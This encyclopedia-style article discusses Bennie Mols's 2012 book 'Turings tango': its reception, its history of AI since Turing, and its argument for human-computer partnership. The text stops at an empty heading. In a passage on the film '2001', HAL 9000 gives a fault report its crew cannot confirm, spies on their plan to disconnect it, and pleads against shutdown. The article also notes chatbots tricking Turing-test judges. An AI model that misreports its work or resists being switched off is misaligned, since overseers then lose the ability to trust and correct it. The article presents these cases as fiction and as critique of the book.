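# Turings tango: Bennie Mols's 2012 book on artificial intelligence and society

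## What is Turings tango, and how was it received?

*Turings tango* is a Dutch popular science book about artificial intelligence (AI) by the science journalist Bennie Mols. Nieuw Amsterdam published it on 22 March 2012 as a 222-page paperback priced at €18.95, and also sold it as an e-book. The subtitle, *waarom de mens de computer de baas blijft*, means roughly "why people remain the computer's master". Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of both the computer and AI, would have turned 100 on 23 June 2012, and that year was the international Alan Turing Year. Mols (2012) explains in his introduction that he used Turing's life and work as a *kapstok*, a coat rack, on which to hang the story of the search for thinking machines.

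In the blurb for the e-book on Storytel's *Turings Tango* (2013), the publisher asked whether computers will become smarter than people, whether robots will take over the care of the sick and the old, and whether they will one day seduce us on the dance floor. Mols's answer to the first question is no. In *2012*, a blog post announcing the book, Mols (2011) summed up his reason as "computers don't descend from the apes". He holds that human thinking and talking grow out of a body and a shared way of life in which no computer takes part. Computers are better than people at memory, precision and calculation, while people are better at learning, recognising patterns and dealing with other people, so he thinks the sensible aim is to find the best way for the two to work together.

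### The author and his sources

Mols, born in 1969, has master's degrees in physics from Eindhoven and in philosophy from the University of Amsterdam, and a 1999 doctorate in physics from Delft. According to *Performer* (2012), his TEDxDelft speaker biography, at eight he wanted to become a professor, but he "failed" and went into journalism instead. By 2012 he had written more than four hundred popular science articles for publications including the daily newspaper *NRC Handelsblad*, the popular science magazine *KIJK* and the engineers' magazine *De Ingenieur*. He had also written several books, including *Opgelost* ("Solved", 2006), on the uses of mathematics and computer science.

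Mols has continued to write about AI since. In *The role of humans in the digital society*, a book chapter written with the AI researcher Virginia Dignum, Mols (2021) still preferred "human plus machine" to "human versus machine" when thinking about many applications. In *Terwijl het Westen zich zorgen maakt over AI*, an article for *NRC*, Mols (2026) wrote that much of the global South puts AI to practical use while the West worries about it.

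The book grew out of Mols's newspaper work. On 25 September 2010 he argued in *NRC Handelsblad* that Turing's test for thinking machines was out of date. Three months later, in *Farewell to the Turing Test*, Mols (2010) reported that Jaap van den Herik, a professor of AI, had discussed the article in the journal of the International Computer Games Association and seemed to agree with him. A year after that, Mols covered the Singularity Summit in New York for *NRC*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil organised this meeting around what he calls the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence.

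Mols names Kurzweil among the people he interviewed for the book, along with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the roboticist Nicholas Roy of MIT and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Henry Markram. They include both believers and scoffers. Dennett had told him earlier in 2011 that the Singularity was "a quasi-funny fantasy", stressing "quasi". Koch pointed out at the summit that nobody yet understood how the 302 nerve cells of a tiny worm work together, let alone those of a human brain.

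In the same announcement, Mols called his book "the first journalistic account" of a century-old quest for AI. Both parts of this promotional claim are inaccurate. The American writer Pamela McCorduck published *Machines Who Think*, a history based on interviews with the field's founders, in 1979, and Mols himself dates the start of the quest to 1950.

### From the Turing Test to the Turing Tango

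The title plays on the Turing Test, which Turing proposed in 1950 as a practical way to settle whether a machine can think. As Mols describes it, a judge chats by keyboard and screen with a person and a machine, without knowing which is which. If the judge can't tell them apart within five minutes, it is fair to say that the machine thinks. One fooled judge would prove little, so Mols works out a pass mark for a whole panel. Judges who always spot the machine score 100 per cent. Judges who can only guess score 50 per cent on average. The machine passes if the judges score no more than 70 per cent, or in other words if at least three in ten take it for the person. Mols remarks that this isn't even a strict demand. (In Turing's paper the 70 per cent belongs to a forecast of how well machines would do by about the year 2000. Turing did not lay it down as a rule for passing, though popular accounts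 often treat it as one.)

The Turing test is a strong test because conversation can turn to any subject. A chess program only needs to be good at chess, but a program that chats with a suspicious stranger needs to use language, know about the world and itself, and at least convincingly appear to have feelings.

Mols proposes replacing the Turing test with the Turing Tango, the question of which combination of person and computer works best. He gives the example of an airliner that lands on autopilot while human pilots keep watch. The tango has no pass or fail result, and Mols offers no score for it. He wants people to ask what a machine can usefully do alongside a human thinker, rather than when it counts as a thinker itself.

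The book has eight chapters. The first four are "Turing's Test", "The computer just babbles", "Checkmate" and "Without a body no brain falls in love". The fifth shares the book's title and, according to Mols's later summary, lists what machines do well and people do badly, and the reverse. In the first chapter, Mols says that the sixth, "Electronic brain comes to life (or not)", will discuss whether a mathematical procedure can capture how the brain works. The seventh, "Wet dream of the nerds", covers Kurzweil and the Singularity, according to a reference in the final chapter. In that chapter, "Turing's Apple", Mols returns to Turing's last years and asks who we want to be in a world full of intelligent machines. The book ends with timelines of AI and of Turing's life, references, a list of video links and an index.

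### The reviews

Most of what can be said about the book's reception comes from a list of reviews that Mols kept on his blog. The list is good evidence of who reviewed the book and how many stars they gave it, but much weaker evidence of what they thought. Mols chose the quotations himself, and authors don't pick hostile ones for a publicity page.

Victor Frölke wrote an early review in the business daily *Het Financieele Dagblad* on 7 April 2012. Mols gives only the headline, which translates as "Smart computer will never be as smart as a human". This is the book's thesis, but without a rating or quotation, it is unclear whether the headline endorses the book or only summarizes it.

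The highest mark came from Belgium, where the Flemish newspaper *De Standaard* gave the book five stars in its literary supplement of 25 May. The reviewer, whom Mols does not name, found it an "impressive plea" with fascinating examples and a fitting tribute to Turing. The biologist and philosopher Geerdt Magiels gave it four stars out of five on the Flemish culture site Cobra.be. He thought Mols had made a plausible case that machines would not soon be as intelligent as people, and he liked how Turing's tragic life ran through the argument.

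The two reviews may not be independent. Both praise Mols for weaving together "harde feiten en heldere gedachten" (hard facts and clear thoughts), a phrase two people are unlikely to come up with separately. Magiels may have written both reviews, or one reviewer may have borrowed from the other. The different star ratings don't settle whether one person wrote both, since newspapers and websites often set their own. Until the *Standaard* reviewer is identified, it is safer not to count the reviews as separate endorsements.

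The most informative review is Martijn van Calmthout's, published in *de Volkskrant* on 16 June. He admired the book as both highly instructive about the technology and "a well-written tirade against over-eager technologists", and called it a must for anyone looking for balance.

Van Calmthout may have recommended a tirade for balance because he thought enthusiasts had been doing most of the talking. Mols also thought so. In his report from the Singularity Summit, he had quoted the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, who complained that journalists would call him, hear that he didn't believe in robots taking over the world, and never use his comment. Van Calmthout liked *Turings tango* but read it as a polemic, whereas the publisher had promoted it as a story about a scientific quest. In the quotation, he praises the book's writing and corrective effect but doesn't say whether he agreed with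 its argument that computers can *never* match people.

Max Pam, a writer and columnist, was less enthusiastic. In the June issue of the magazine *HP/De Tijd*, he gave the book three stars, the lowest rating on the list. Three stars usually mean that a reviewer had reservations, but Mols quotes only one line from the review, "It is a cheerful book."

Jos Wassink gave the book four stars in *Delta*, the university paper of TU Delft, and called it a "topper" with a clear argument and well-chosen examples. Delft was a somewhat friendly venue, since it had awarded Mols his doctorate and in 2008 had published his book about its PhD research. Mols also quotes the blogger "De lachende theoloog" (the laughing theologian), who recommended the book as a realistic overview of where AI stood and added that the beautiful cover was surely designed with the help of a computer, but not by one.

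The review excerpts don't show any reviewer disputing the central argument, but given who selected them, they don't establish that every reviewer accepted it. The closest thing to a public challenge on record is a debate with the roboticist Pieter Jonker, which Mols announced for 28 November 2012 at Eindhoven University of Technology. Mols was to defend his claim that AI will never surpass human intelligence.

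### Publicity, lectures and the missing English edition

The book got a good deal of attention for a Dutch work of popular science, much of it in publications Mols already worked for. *NRC Handelsblad* printed an extract on 17 March, five days before publication. The careers magazine *Intermediair* ran a cover story on 20 April giving four reasons why robots will never take power, and pieces on Turing or AI followed in *Filosofie Magazine*, *De Ingenieur* and *KIJK*. Mols wrote these articles himself, so they are evidence of his argument's reach rather than of agreement with it. Other journalists interviewed him for *Delta*, for *I/O Magazine*, which covers Dutch computing research, and for the Protestant daily *Reformatorisch Dagblad*.

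Mols also lists seven radio appearances between 26 February and 22 June. One was a two-hour programme broadcast live from a kitchen in Antwerp. Another was on 7 June, the anniversary of Turing's death. The last was on the eve of the centenary of Turing's birth, in a segment he shared with Pieter Geelen, co-founder of the navigation company TomTom.

Mols started lecturing before the book went on sale, giving "From Turing's Test to Turing's tango" at a conference in Utrecht on 7 March. His calendar for October listed six talks in ten days, including one at a conference in Brussels where Dennett was also on the programme. For November he had planned a children's lecture on whether a robot, like a person, looks in the mirror every morning.

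Of Mols's talks, the one at TEDxDelft on 5 October probably reached the widest audience, because he gave it in English and it went online. He announced it as a talk about the one thing no computer or robot will ever manage, and what that means for people. According to the organisers' write-up, *Robots have no urge to reproduce* (TEDxDelft, 2012), he ended by asking the audience to think of human and artificial intelligence as "two perfect tango dancers".

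*Turings tango* never came out in English, though Mols used his blog in December 2011 to invite interested publishers to contact him. A later profile, the European Science-Media Hub's *Bennie Mols*, lists the book as "in Dutch only". On 12 March 2013 Mols posted an English version of the last chapter, which gives his full conclusion, on his blog. The British publisher Canbury Press issued an English edition of *Hallo Robot*, a later book he wrote with Nieske Vergunst, in 2018.

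The phrase spread a little in English. *Reverse Turing Test* (2015), a post on a Dutch blog, appeared a year after a chatbot named Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of its judges that it was human. The blogger thought it was time to worry less about making machines pass for people and more about whether people could use technology to become more human. Crediting Mols, the blogger urged readers to dance "Turing's tango" with the human in the lead.

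## How does the book tell the history of AI since Turing?

The first chapter opens at the Leicestershire marathon on 23 August 1947, where spectators briefly thought a pig had escaped because the man in fifth place was grunting in time with his steps. He was Alan Turing, then 35 and working at the National Physical Laboratory in London. He had designed a computer there, the Automatic Computing Engine, and its slow construction frustrated him. He finished in 2 hours, 46 minutes and 3 seconds, thirteen minutes behind the winner. Mols imagines Turing's thoughts during the race, from musings about the brain in the first hour to stray words in the second and nothing in the third. Mols uses this fiction to make the point that Turing, who took the brain for a computer, needed his body to switch off his thoughts.

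Mols finds the same theme in a letter Turing wrote in 1932 to the mother of Christopher Morcom, a school friend who had died of tuberculosis. Turing supposed that spirits might communicate without bodies but would then have nothing to do. In the last chapter Mols complains that Turing later separated intelligence from the body and its social surroundings, first in the Turing machine and then in the Turing Test.

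### A machine with limits

In 1928 the mathematician David Hilbert asked whether some method could decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. To answer him, Turing had to define what a method is, and in 1936 he did so by imagining a machine. It has an endless tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads the square beneath it and can write or erase a symbol there. A table of instructions determines what the head does next. Mols lets the head jump to any place on the tape, whereas Turing's moves one square at a time, which is slower but lets the machine compute exactly the same things. Since a table of instructions is itself a string of symbols, a "universal" machine can read any other machine's table from its tape and imitate it. Today's general-purpose computers are based on this idea.

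Mols reports that the answer to Hilbert's question was no, but he doesn't show why. The usual modern argument starts by supposing that some machine could always tell whether another machine will eventually stop or run for ever. Someone could then build a second machine that takes any machine's table, determines whether that machine would stop with its own table on the tape, and does the opposite. With its own table on the tape, this second machine would stop if and only if it ran for ever. That is impossible, so no machine can predict stopping in every case. Hilbert's method can't exist either, because "this machine stops" can be turned into a mathematical statement, which the method would settle.

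For Mols, this means that the computer's limits were proven before anyone had built one. He returns to this point at the end of the book, when he doubts that the brain is a computer. The limits support that doubt only if the human intellect is free from them. Turing (1950) answered the same objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by remarking that people had only stated this, "without any sort of proof".

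### The codebreaker's test

During the war Turing helped to break Germany's Enigma codes with Bombes, electromechanical machines that improved on Polish designs. In Mols's account, this work brought Turing, a theorist, closer to real machinery and made him want to build an "electronic brain". Most of his colleagues wanted computers for calculation, but Turing hoped to learn from them how the brain works. Mols sensibly explains that Turing's 1950 test used all-round human intelligence as its standard because computers were new, nobody knew how they would develop, and human intelligence was the obvious goal.

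Mols's pass mark, at least three judges in ten taking the machine for a person, is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose that some judges recognise the machine and the rest guess, half of them correctly. A machine that just passes has then left 60 per cent of the judges unable to tell. The other 40 per cent recognise it, and the 30 per cent who guess correctly bring the share of right verdicts to 70 per cent.

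Turing himself proposed judging the game by a comparison and gave no percentage. He asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with a machine as in a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman. Jack Copeland, a philosopher and Turing scholar, points out in his introduction to Turing's paper that this comparison is part of how the test is scored. If men fooled the interrogator 40 times in a hundred, the machine would have to do so too. In a BBC discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury that would judge "quite a number of times".

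Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, explains that promoters of practical contests turned Turing's 70 per cent forecast into a rule because it is the least vague of the four versions of the question in Turing's paper. Gonçalves reads the 30 per cent as rhetorical, a round number used to evoke a future in which people talk of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, likewise thinks that later readers have turned a playful paper into a serious benchmark.

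The date of Turing's prediction matters more to Mols's story than the percentage. Mols says Turing predicted that computers would pass the test before 2000, and by that measure the field had failed. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot calls this prediction a myth. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said it would take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, so 2052 at the earliest. His milder forecast, which concerned five minutes of questioning by an average interrogator, did fail.

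### HAL and the chatbots

Mols's example of a machine that would easily pass the Turing test is HAL 9000, the ship's talking computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Mols reprints the scene in which a BBC interviewer asks whether HAL has real emotions. An astronaut replies that it acts as if it does, but that nobody knows. Later, the crew stop trusting HAL after it reports a fault they can't find, and one of them pulls out its memory modules while it pleads, tells him it is afraid and finally sings "Daisy Bell". Mols asks where the real HAL is. HAL is a hard standard for real programs to meet, because scriptwriters wrote both sides of its conversations.

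To show how far hardware had come since Turing's day, Mols compares a laptop with the EDSAC of 1949, which he calls the first stored-program electronic computer. He says the EDSAC had just over a megabyte of memory, but it had a few kilobytes at most. Even the Manchester machine in Turing's 1950 paper held only 174,380 binary digits, or about 22 kilobytes. Mols therefore understates the progress when he says the laptop had thousands of times the EDSAC's memory, since a laptop with a few gigabytes had about a million times as much. The EDSAC was also not the first stored-program computer. The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* places the first stored-program digital computer at Manchester.

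Chapter 2 presents three chatbots from newest to oldest to show how little chatbots changed in 44 years. On 28 August 2010 Mols chatted with Ramona 4.0, a creation of Ray Kurzweil's that drew partly on Wikipedia. It gave its favourite food as lasagna with "in-vitro beef and cloned cheese". When Mols asked how that tasted, it replied, "Taste is a form of direct chemoreception". He noticed that it recited facts he hadn't asked for and couldn't talk about personal experience. He also suspected that a typing error, "they key" for "the key", was there to make it look human. But Ramona's next reply repeated the sentence with the same error, so it was probably a stored line that somebody had mistyped.

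Mols goes from Ramona back to the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991. The American businessman Hugh Loebner had promised $100,000 for the first chatbot to pass the Turing Test, and Daniel Dennett headed a panel that helped prepare the event. Six programs took part. A judge who asked one of them for a joke got his own words back with the pronouns scrambled. After three contests, the Harvard professor Stuart Shieber concluded that chatbots had hardly advanced in 25 years.

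Dennett wanted to replace open conversation with set tasks that good researchers could manage, such as analysing pronouns or handling arguments with unstated assumptions. He likened these to the compulsory figures in skating. He thought the contest would otherwise attract amateurs relying on tricks, and compared it to a race to the foot of a mountain in which nobody would enter a Ferrari, because any car could win by driving off the cliff and landing upside down on the finish line. Loebner kept his rules. Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer, thought the prize did the field more harm than good and offered $100 to anyone who could persuade Loebner to drop it.

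Mols uses the contest to show both that the Turing test is a poor goal for research and that machines were still hopeless at conversation. Dennett's objection supports the first point but weakens the second, because if the best programs were not entered, the results mainly show what hobbyists could do.

Gonçalves goes further and denies that anyone has ever run a real Turing test. Turing wanted a machine that learned its abilities, and in 1951 he called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange its experiences so that it developed as its makers had already planned. He was less strict about the game itself. According to IEEE Spectrum, he said in the 1952 broadcast that the machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man.

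The first Loebner winner was, by Mols's account, little more than a variant of ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966. ELIZA played a psychotherapist by rephrasing the user's sentences. When a teenager typed that her boyfriend had made her come here, the program replied "Your boyfriend made you come here". Weizenbaum was alarmed by how people took to it. His secretary knew it was a program, yet sent colleagues out of the room so that she could confide in it. A psychiatric journal published the idea that such programs could help hundreds of patients an hour. Weizenbaum loathed this idea because he believed machines would never understand people at the deepest level and that nobody should leave emotional care to them.

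Mols shares this worry and returns to it in the last chapter, when he discusses robots for the elderly. ELIZA is strong evidence that people readily see a mind behind a few stock replies, though much weaker evidence about what a better program might do. That readiness is a problem for a test that relies on human judges.

### Winning without understanding

The book's introduction starts with Watson, the IBM computer that beat Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Mols finds this victory more astonishing than the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, because chess has fixed rules and a finite number of positions, while the quiz is full of humour, irony and metaphor. But he thinks both machines won with brute calculating power instead of the learned insight that AI's founders had dreamed of in the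 1950s. The introduction gives those dreams only a sentence or so.

In his newspaper report from the Singularity Summit, Mols quotes Jennings comparing the match to having a steel monster come at him at a constant speed. At the same meeting, IBM's Dan Cerrutti said the company wanted a system that could check a doctor's diagnosis against medical literature and the patient's records, and didn't care whether Watson was smarter than a person. That plan fits Mols's idea of a tango far better than the quiz did.

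The charge of brute force fits Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second. It fits Watson less well, because IBM's engineers trained Watson on thousands of old quiz questions so that it learned which kinds of evidence were reliable. The contrast also weakens Turing's case less than Mols suggests. Turing asked whether machines might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a person does. Copeland infers that Turing meant passing the test to be sufficient for thinking, but not necessary.

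The history, written in early 2012, is also dated in its treatment of learning. Artificial neural networks are programs made of many simple units that adjust the strength of their connections as they work through examples. Researchers had been building them since the 1950s, but Mols doesn't mention them in the introduction, the first chapter or the last, so any discussion of them must be in the chapters between. He notes that Turing saw a newborn's brain as an unorganised machine that learning gradually organises. But he doesn't mention there the closing section of the 1950 paper, in which Turing proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it, and mentioned experiments of his own. The unorganised machines in Turing's 1948 report were early relatives of neural networks, made of simple units with random connections. Leaving out this side of his work makes Turing seem more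 concerned with fixed rules and pure logic than he was.

Few journalists would have chosen differently in March 2012. That autumn a neural network from the University of Toronto won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field shifted towards neural networks. Kosters's lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), give the state of the art at the end of 2018 as AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It still calculated ahead, but it had learned to judge positions, which is much closer to what Mols says the founders wanted.

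### Turing's last years

The final chapter returns to Turing in February 1952, when two detectives took fingerprints in his house near Manchester after a burglary. Turing suspected a friend of Arnold Murray, his nineteen-year-old lover, and made up a story for the police to keep Murray out of it. The detectives realized the story was false, and he told them everything. Sex between men was a crime, and on 31 March a court found him guilty. He chose a year of hormone treatment over prison.

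Mols connects each part of Turing's case to his argument. He writes that Turing, who invented the imitation game, couldn't play one himself and found Enigma easier to break than social codes. Turing saw the mind as a machine, and Mols describes his doctors as treating him like a biochemical machine in need of reprogramming. Mols adds that about one hundred thousand British men suffered the same hormone treatment, but he gives no source. He seems to have confused this number with estimates of how many men the courts convicted of homosexual offences, most of whom never received hormones.

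By then Turing had moved on to biology. He wanted to know how a ball of identical cells can grow into a body with distinct parts. His example was Hydra, which Mols calls a worm, though it is a polyp related to jellyfish. Turing modelled it as a ring of cells containing two chemicals that react with each other and spread from cell to cell. Under the right conditions, small chance differences in the chemicals' concentrations grow into evenly spaced peaks, which could mark where tentacles will form. He did the calculations on Manchester's new computer.

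Turing died of cyanide poisoning on 7 June 1954, aged 41. Mols writes that Turing bit into an apple "that he himself had poisoned", and only afterwards mentions that nobody tested the apple. In June 2012, three months after the book came out, Copeland argued that the evidence did not establish suicide and that Turing might have accidentally inhaled cyanide fumes from his home experiments. Mols left the sentence unchanged in the English version he posted in March 2013. The detail is important to the chapter, because he named it after the apple and made the apple a symbol of a man deciding his own fate.

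The chapter also includes a claim about Turing that Mols labels as speculation. Mols thinks that if Turing had lived a few decades longer, he would have concluded that parts of human intelligence are not computable and stopped seeing the brain as a computer. Mols cites Turing's move from logic to living cells as evidence.

Turing's move to biology is at least as much evidence against Mols's guess as for it, since he was using equations and a computer to explain how living things grow. His letters fit the guess even less well. In about June 1951, a few months before he reported his results on growth, he wrote to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley that any attempt to draw a sharp line between what machine and brain can do "will fail". Gonçalves, who published the letter, shows that Turing thought a large and fast enough computer could in principle reproduce the behaviour of a network of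 neurons, though he allowed that people might never have enough storage or find the right program. Turing also told Worsley that nobody would ever make a man that way, and that the result would be "another species of the thinking genus". This comes close to Mols's view that artificial intelligence differs in kind from human intelligence, except that Turing was willing to call it thinking.

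## Why did Mols think computers would never match people, and what did he want instead?

In chapter 8 Mols condenses his case against humanlike AI, meaning a machine with the general intelligence of a person, into three steps:

1. A computer can talk and think like a person only if it can take part in the life that people share.
2. It can't take part, because it doesn't move around in the world and its abilities have no roots in a body, in nature or in a social group.
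3. So a computer can never think and talk like a person.

For the first step, he gives examples of how conversation depends on shared experience. Dutch people greet each other with *goeiesmorgens*, a mangled "good morning" from the television comedy *Jiskefet*. The literal meaning hardly matters, because the word signals a shared sense of humour. Thinking without words also depends on experience. Mols grew up among bicycles and notices cycle paths without effort, while visitors who grew up without them walk along Amsterdam's cycle paths as if they were pavements and don't recognise the bell behind them. For the second step, he describes the computer as an isolated manipulator of symbols that needs people to supply its input and interpret its output.

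### Does "never" follow?

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "can't" in the second means "never will be able to". But the second premise describes the computers of 2012. Mols concedes that a robot, which is a computer with senses and a body, could in theory share our life, but he compares this to the possibility of world peace breaking out tomorrow. He dismisses it because six decades of research had found no promising way to achieve it. No robot was close to going to a pub, seducing a dance partner and waking up with a hangover.

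Sixty years without a route to such a robot is a good reason to expect none soon, but not much reason to say "never". At a symposium in Nijmegen in November 2010, which Mols reported on, the roboticist Nicholas Roy was more careful, saying there were no experimental data at all on when robots might become smarter than people. He was mocking Kurzweil's forecasts, but the lack of data weakens the case for "never" just as much. Researchers also disagreed about "never". In a survey at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41 per cent thought computers would never simulate human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought they would, but only after more than fifty years.

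The first premise is also weaker than the examples suggest. A tourist on a cycle path still thinks like a human being and lacks only one piece of local knowledge, which he or she will usually learn after one near miss. People can also learn catchphrases second-hand. Most English readers of chapter 8 have never seen *Jiskefet*, but Mols explains to them in a few lines what *goeiesmorgens* is for.

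A machine might likewise learn about shared life from what people write, because novels, letters and online arguments constantly mention in passing the everyday facts that encyclopaedias leave out. In September 2010 Mols had argued against something close to this. He wrote that every child knows a dropped glass breaks and the water runs away, though nobody tells the child so and no encyclopaedia mentions it. He concluded that a computer without senses needs programmers to enter such facts by hand, which a project called CYC had been trying to do for decades without success.

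Mols had himself reported the other half of the answer from the Nijmegen symposium. It was a "silent revolution", in which programs used statistics to extract meaning from the mass of text, pictures and sound on the web, instead of following rules that programmers had written. He doesn't consider in chapter 8 how this might affect his argument. Language models, which train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, later took the approach much further. In *Toen de papegaai begon te denken* ("When the parrot began to think"), Mols (2025) describes them as having learned from enormous amounts of text and from human feedback. Reading about broken glasses may not give a program the understanding that comes from dropping one, but the premise covers talking as well as thinking, and reading may be enough for talking.

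After the three steps, Mols argues that a computer can't surpass human intelligence if it can't talk and think like a person. This doesn't follow, as his own chess example shows, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov without thinking like him. Frank van Harmelen, a professor of AI in Amsterdam, had given Mols an even clearer example in 2010. A Boeing 747 flies, even though it would fail any test of flying that depended on imitating birds.

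Mols could reply that human intelligence consists above all of social-emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise and respond to social situations and feelings, so a machine without it hasn't surpassed people. That is a defensible use of the word "intelligence", but it makes the conclusion much less reassuring, because a machine could outdo everyone at mathematics, medicine and engineering and still not count as more intelligent than a person.

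Mols also shields his conclusion from the most obvious counter-evidence by writing that if a computer ever passes the Turing Test, it will do so by tricks and not because it shares human life. This was fair for the chatbots he knew. He was one of the thirty judges at the June 2014 test that Eugene Goostman passed, and he describes in Communications of the ACM how he unmasked one of the programs. He asked it personal questions, because a chatbot has no life story and struggles to make up a consistent one. When he asked about its favourite memory, it replied, "I favor complete impartiality." But if every future pass is a trick too, then no conversation, however good, could count against him, and his first premise would become a definition of talking like a person rather than a claim about what machines can do.

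### Turing, Kurzweil and Jonker

Turing's 1950 paper answered nine arguments against thinking machines, "at least to his own satisfaction", as The New Atlantis puts it. The argument closest to Mols's is that a machine might do many things but would never fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought people mostly reached such conclusions by generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and built for narrow purposes. Mols similarly generalises from sixty years of AI research.

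Turing thought it would be idiotic to build a machine to enjoy strawberries, but he conceded that a machine's inability to enjoy them would make it harder for a person and a machine to be friends as two people can. He responded to the point that machines lack a body by citing Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, whose education showed that a pupil can learn as long as pupil and teacher can communicate in both directions. Keller is weaker evidence than he suggests, because she had a sense of touch, a body and a family.

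Mols argues that having a body and a life affects what someone has to say, even over a keyboard. In chapter 1 he quotes Turing's remark that the test makes it irrelevant whether a machine could shine in a beauty contest, but that remark excludes only appearance. Turing took the body's role in language seriously. In his 1948 report he called learning languages the most human of the activities a machine might attempt, and doubted that it was feasible because it seemed to depend so much on sense organs and movement.

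At the Singularity Summit in October 2011, Mols tried out his slogan about the apes on Kurzweil. Kurzweil answered that computers descend from people, who descend from apes, so biological evolution flows into technological evolution. He added that computers were catching up in the areas where people were still better.

The first half of this reply is a play on the word "descent". Mols uses it to mean inheriting traits such as a body, hunger and a need for company, which people don't pass on to the computers they build. But his slogan doesn't prove much either, since aeroplanes don't descend from birds and still fly. Kurzweil's remark about catching up is the part that matters, because anyone can check it over time. Mols quotes it and moves on to Turing without answering.

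Pieter Jonker of TU Delft debated against Mols in Eindhoven in November 2012. He had explained his views that spring in an interview for the Rathenau Institute's *Overal robots* (2012), a Dutch study of robots in society.

Jonker's group was building a "curious robot" that drove around, picked things up, looked at them and asked people what they were for. It would have to learn to recognise a cup, grasp it, and know that liquid runs out when the cup is held upside down. This is almost the same kind of knowledge as in Mols's example of the falling glass, and Jonker expected a robot to acquire it much as a child does. He also imagined robots downloading the results of computer simulations, which he compared to going to school, and then practising in the real world. He thought that in about forty years some robots would have something like childhood traumas because previous owners had brought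 them up badly.

A robot of that kind would have a body and a history among people, which Mols's second premise rules out, so Jonker gives a reason to doubt that premise. But he doesn't claim that the conclusion is false. He didn't predict in the interview that robots would overtake people, and he called teaching them about cups a big job.

### Two ways of staying the boss

The book's subtitle has two meanings in Dutch. To *de baas blijven* over a rival is to stay better than him, but a *baas* is also a boss. Mols uses both meanings in his English announcement of the book, where he writes that "man will stay in charge" and then explains that computer intelligence will never exceed human intelligence.

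People can control a machine that outperforms them. Someone who loses to a chess computer, for example, can still switch it off. But being better than a machine doesn't guarantee control over it. Mols opens chapter 8 with computer scientist Pedro Domingos's remark that computers are "really, really dumb" but have taken over the world anyway. Mols himself complains about cash machines and telephone menus that force people to adapt to them.

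People can judge a machine's decisions more easily when they are more capable than the machine. HAL's crew can't confirm its fault report, and HAL reads their lips and learns that they plan to disconnect it. The further a machine is ahead of its supervisors, the less they can rely on checking its work, and the more they depend on rules set in advance about what it may do alone and who may stop it.

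Mols thinks we *shouldn't want* computers as politicians, judges, therapists, mediators or educators, because they don't share our life. This is his one argument for human control that could still hold if computers were excellent at the work. He goes further in the 2021 chapter he wrote with Virginia Dignum. They treat how much control people should keep as an open question, and want policymakers, regulators and society at large to set the purposes that engineers then build into the technology.

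### The tango as a design problem

Mols's idea of a partnership goes back to his *NRC* article of September 2010, headlined, in translation, "The computer just babbles: away with the Turing Test". Much of it came from Johan van Benthem, a professor of logic in Amsterdam and at Stanford. He told Mols that over sixty years machine intelligence had extended human intelligence rather than competed with it, and that the interesting question was which extensions work and why. The Turing Tango is essentially this question under another name. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had proposed a similar partnership in 1960, a "man-computer symbiosis" in which people would set the goals and computers would do the routine work.

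Jaap van den Herik's response only partly endorses the article. Mols wanted to drop the test partly because machines were so bad at it, while van den Herik wanted to give it up because he worried that they were becoming too powerful for it to be fair. He argued that a fair test needs two equally capable contestants, and that a person and a computer were a reasonable match from 1950 to about 1990. Since then, supercomputers and the internet had outgrown what nature allows a single human brain, and he wondered whether a whole network still counted as a suitable opponent. He didn't take up the idea of a partnership.

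In the book, the partnership starts from a list of strengths. Mols's own summary of December 2011 adds a few items to the obvious ones: computers are good at searching through data and never get tired, while people cope with vagueness, can do many different jobs and are creative. He then offers five observations to guide the design:

- People are physical and social beings, so their intelligence is primarily social and emotional.
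- Evolution has tied them to nature, and real nature seems to do them more good than a simulation.
- They have always made tools, so it makes no sense to reject technology as unnatural, though each new tool changes its users and needs a fresh assessment.
- AI is spreading through everyday technology.
- AI is different from human intelligence.

These statements about people and machines leave a designer to work out what to build. Mols comes closest to a rule when he says that machines should adapt to us, as the handle of a well-made hammer fits the hand. His good examples are a robot vehicle on Mars, Google's search engine, car navigation and the autopilot. Each does something that people can't do or do badly, which is what he means by practical AI.

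Finding out which combination of people and computers works best requires studying how control passes between them, as well as how they divide the work. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France plane over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched itself off. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots and the autopilot had their usual strengths, but the partnership failed at the handover.

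Mols uses Fukushima as an example of robots being absent when people needed them. After the tsunami of March 2011 wrecked the nuclear power station there, no robots appeared for four weeks, and people had to fight the fires and make repairs in dangerous places. Yet Japan was a leader in robotics, with machines that could play the violin or conduct a wedding. Mols calls these toys for the stage. The first robots to enter the reactor buildings, that April, were American, and workers steered them from a distance. This was the kind of partnership Mols means by a tango, because the robots were exposed to the radiation while people made the decisions.

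### The seal and the cat

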